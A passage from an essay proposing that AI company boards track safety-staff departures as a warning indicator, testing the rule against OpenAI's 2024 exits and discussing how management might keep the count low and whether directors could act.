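This right of reply would have been useful in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Korbak and, by his account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), put none of its reasons in writing. The committee could have had the company's reasons and the three researchers' answers before the researchers published their letter, a week after their dismissal. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI repeated that it keeps employment matters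 private. That is a fair reason to withhold details from the public, but not from its own directors.

Some directors may be witnesses. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers said they had communicated with outside organisations "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If so, those directors should give evidence to an inquiry and leave others to run it.

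The committee should ask management which tests will stop or slip because of the departures, and who will carry them out before the next launch. It should ask whether anyone who left objected to a decision, and what happened to the objection. It also needs to know how much staff and computing power the company promised the team, and to see records of what the team received. It should ask those who left which document they would read first if they were directors.

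The minutes should record the evidence the committee read, its conclusion, any director's dissent and the date of the next check. They should also give the reason for any decision to do nothing, though one sentence is enough when someone left to move abroad with their family. Stronger measures, such as delaying a launch, should depend on what the inquiry finds, not on the number of departures.

### Replaying 2024

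How soon would these rules have alerted OpenAI's board in 2024? The answer depends on the period, and on whether dismissals count.

| Rule for five departures | Who completes the five | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling 90 days, all departures | Kokotajlo or O'Keefe | By 17 April |
| Rolling 90 days, resignations only | Krueger or Sutskever | 14 May |
| Calendar quarter, all departures | Krueger or Sutskever | 14 May |
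| Calendar quarter, resignations only | Leike | 16 May |

The rolling count starts with Saunders, who left on 15 February, and Lowe, who left in March. OpenAI then dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, bringing the count to four by mid-April. El Observador reports that Kokotajlo resigned before 17 April, so the count had reached five by then. It may have reached five sooner if O'Keefe left earlier that month. All five departures fall within about 62 days, so the missing exact dates don't affect the result.

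Excluding dismissals delays the alarm by about four weeks. Only four people had resigned by the end of April, if Lowe's exit was a resignation, and the next two left on 14 May. A calendar-quarter count is just as late even if it includes dismissals, because it resets on 1 April and drops Saunders and Lowe. A company that calculated the count only at the end of the quarter would not have noticed until 30 June.

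Some of these people may not belong in the count. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that Izmailov had moved from Superalignment to work on reasoning before his dismissal, so a list made on 1 January might have excluded him. O'Keefe worked on policy, which a narrow definition of safety staff would leave out. The indicator still triggers in April if either counts, though perhaps as late as the 30th, and on 14 May if neither does.

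The size of the list matters more, because a longer list needs a higher threshold. A threshold of five departures suits Kokotajlo's group of about 30. If OpenAI had listed its wider safety staff of roughly 110, it would have needed a threshold of about 11 to keep false alarms similarly rare, and only six known departures had occurred by the end of April. A large company should therefore count departures separately for each of its main safety groups and accept that more counts will produce more false alarms.

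Individual events would have alerted the board at least as early as the departure count. OpenAI's dismissals alone would have started an inquiry by mid-April. If Sutskever stopped leading Superalignment when he stopped coming to the office in November 2023, a rule about team heads who no longer do the work would have applied months earlier. Later triggers would have included the exits of Sutskever and Leike and the closure of their team, all within four days in May, then Mądry's reassignment in July and the closure of AGI Readiness in October. The count mainly shows the committee that other people were leaving too.

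An alarm on 17 April would have come 26 days before OpenAI launched GPT-4o. With a two-week deadline, the committee would have met by 1 May, 12 days before the launch, and could have asked how much time the company had left for safety tests. With a 30-day deadline, it would have met on 17 May, the day OpenAI closed Superalignment. The slower counts would have set off the alarm after the launch.

Leike still worked at OpenAI in April, and he would probably have told an independent interviewer about his team's shortage of computing power while the directors could still address it. The directors might also have learned about the exit agreements from Kokotajlo before reporters did.

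It is less clear what the directors should have concluded. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued that either OpenAI had turned against taking safety seriously or the people who left were delusional. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a worried researcher to work, so such a person would leave only if the company had given up on safety. He rejected the idea that they left because their work had become obsolete, since Sutskever and Leike could have moved to well-paid jobs making models more capable.

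Salib's argument is reasonable for Leike, who said much the same, but it depends on OpenAI being hard to replace as an employer. Leike found similar work at Anthropic, so a researcher could leave because another company was somewhat better. The argument also explains little about the five or six departures in the April count, which included two dismissals and two people whose reasons nobody has published. A committee would have had good grounds to investigate in April, but not yet to accept either of Salib's explanations.

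After the first alarm, the rolling count would have stayed at five or more until at least 11 August. Repeating the alarm every day would be useless, so the committee should ask for an update after every three further departures and close the inquiry only when the count has fallen.

The year 2024 is an easy test for a rule, since people study that year at OpenAI because so many staff left. The replay can't show how often the rule would have triggered in quiet years. OpenAI's directors could find out from the company's old personnel records.

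### Ways to keep the count low

Management could pay people to stay. Suppose four safety staff leave in April, and the company offers everyone else on the list $500,000 to remain until August. By late July, all four departures have dropped out of the 90-day count. A fifth person leaves in August and two more leave in September, but the count reaches only three. The payments may still be worthwhile, since the company keeps its experienced staff for longer. The page should list retention payments to safety staff and their end dates, so that the committee knows when payments may be keeping the count low. The year's total, shown beside the expected number, would also include all seven departures.

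A frozen list stops managers from relabelling someone who has just resigned, but they can still shorten the next list. If the list has 40 names one January and 28 the next, but only three people have left the company, somebody has removed at least nine others. Internal audit should give the committee the names of those removed. The company should also keep counting anyone who was on either of the last two lists.

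Hiring is harder to check. A company that wants fewer resignations could avoid hiring applicants who have criticised AI companies or worked for independent safety groups. Its departure rate would fall, and every row of the page could look normal. A committee member could read a sample of rejected applications, but a manager can always give another reason for a rejection.

Companies would have this incentive even without an indicator, because public resignations already embarrass them. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says outside pressure works partly because companies fear that their staff will see them as "the bad guys" and become harder to keep and recruit. A confidential count adds a little to that fear. It would add much more if executives' bonuses depended on it, so the board should not tie their pay to the indicator.

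Directors might also stop talking to safety staff because they have a number to look at. In the 2024 replay, the rule that counts only resignations puts OpenAI at four departures at the end of April, one below the threshold. A board that waited for the fifth would have missed the chance to hear from Kokotajlo, who had already lost confidence in the company's leaders.

To prevent this, the committee could meet a few safety staff without their managers twice a year, whether or not anything has triggered an inquiry. It should choose them from the list at random, because management, if it chose, would probably send the most contented ones. These meetings might be more useful than the count, but the count can still force a meeting in a month when nobody would otherwise have arranged one.

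### Whether the board could act

The events of November 2023 suggest a more serious problem, which is that a board may be unable to enforce a decision it has the legal power to make. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, but the staff revolt forced them to take him back. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him, lost their seats. Better figures would not have changed that outcome.

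That board had also lacked information. Toner said the directors did not know about the launch of ChatGPT until it was public (D'Cruze, 2024, *OpenAI board defends CEO Sam Altman against allegations made by former members*). A page that bypassed the chief executive would have helped keep the board informed, but only about staff.

The next board had plenty of information about the departures from the newspapers. On 26 May 2024, Toner and McCauley cited the loss of senior safety staff, among other things, as a bad sign for OpenAI's ability to govern itself. Four days later, the new directors replied that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of nearly daily contact, as The Hindu's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* reported. They may have investigated the departures privately and found nothing wrong. But a board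 that trusted Altman this much could also have responded to the April alarm by asking him about it and accepting his answer.

OpenAI also had no safety and security committee to receive the alarm, which would have gone off 41 days before the company announced one on 28 May. Altman, the chief executive, had rejoined the board in March. The procedure therefore needs a committee that has no executives, has its own budget for a lawyer, and can interview staff without asking management.

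Departures can also weaken the board's position directly. Of the eight people Transformer counted as leaving by May 2024, four (Aschenbrenner, O'Keefe, Kokotajlo and Leike) appear not to have signed the letter demanding Altman's return, compared with about one in 20 employees overall. Leike did call on the board to resign, so not signing didn't always mean supporting the directors. Still, if employees can decide a conflict between the board and the chief executive, a board that loses its safety staff may lose the people most willing to listen to its side.

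Employees could matter at Anthropic too. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors, which should make those directors more independent of the founders. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trustees have a practical reason to watch which employees leave.

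A company could also send the page to an outside evaluator, so that someone outside the company would know if the board ignored an alarm. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff of the evaluator METR "employee-like access" to its systems, The Wall Street Journal reports. According to the same article, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, so an agreement to share the page would have to prevent the company from removing the departure figures.

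If the directors don't want to act and nobody outside can question them, the page will achieve very little. The minutes would at least let a later board, a regulator or a court establish when the directors received the warning and what they did about it.
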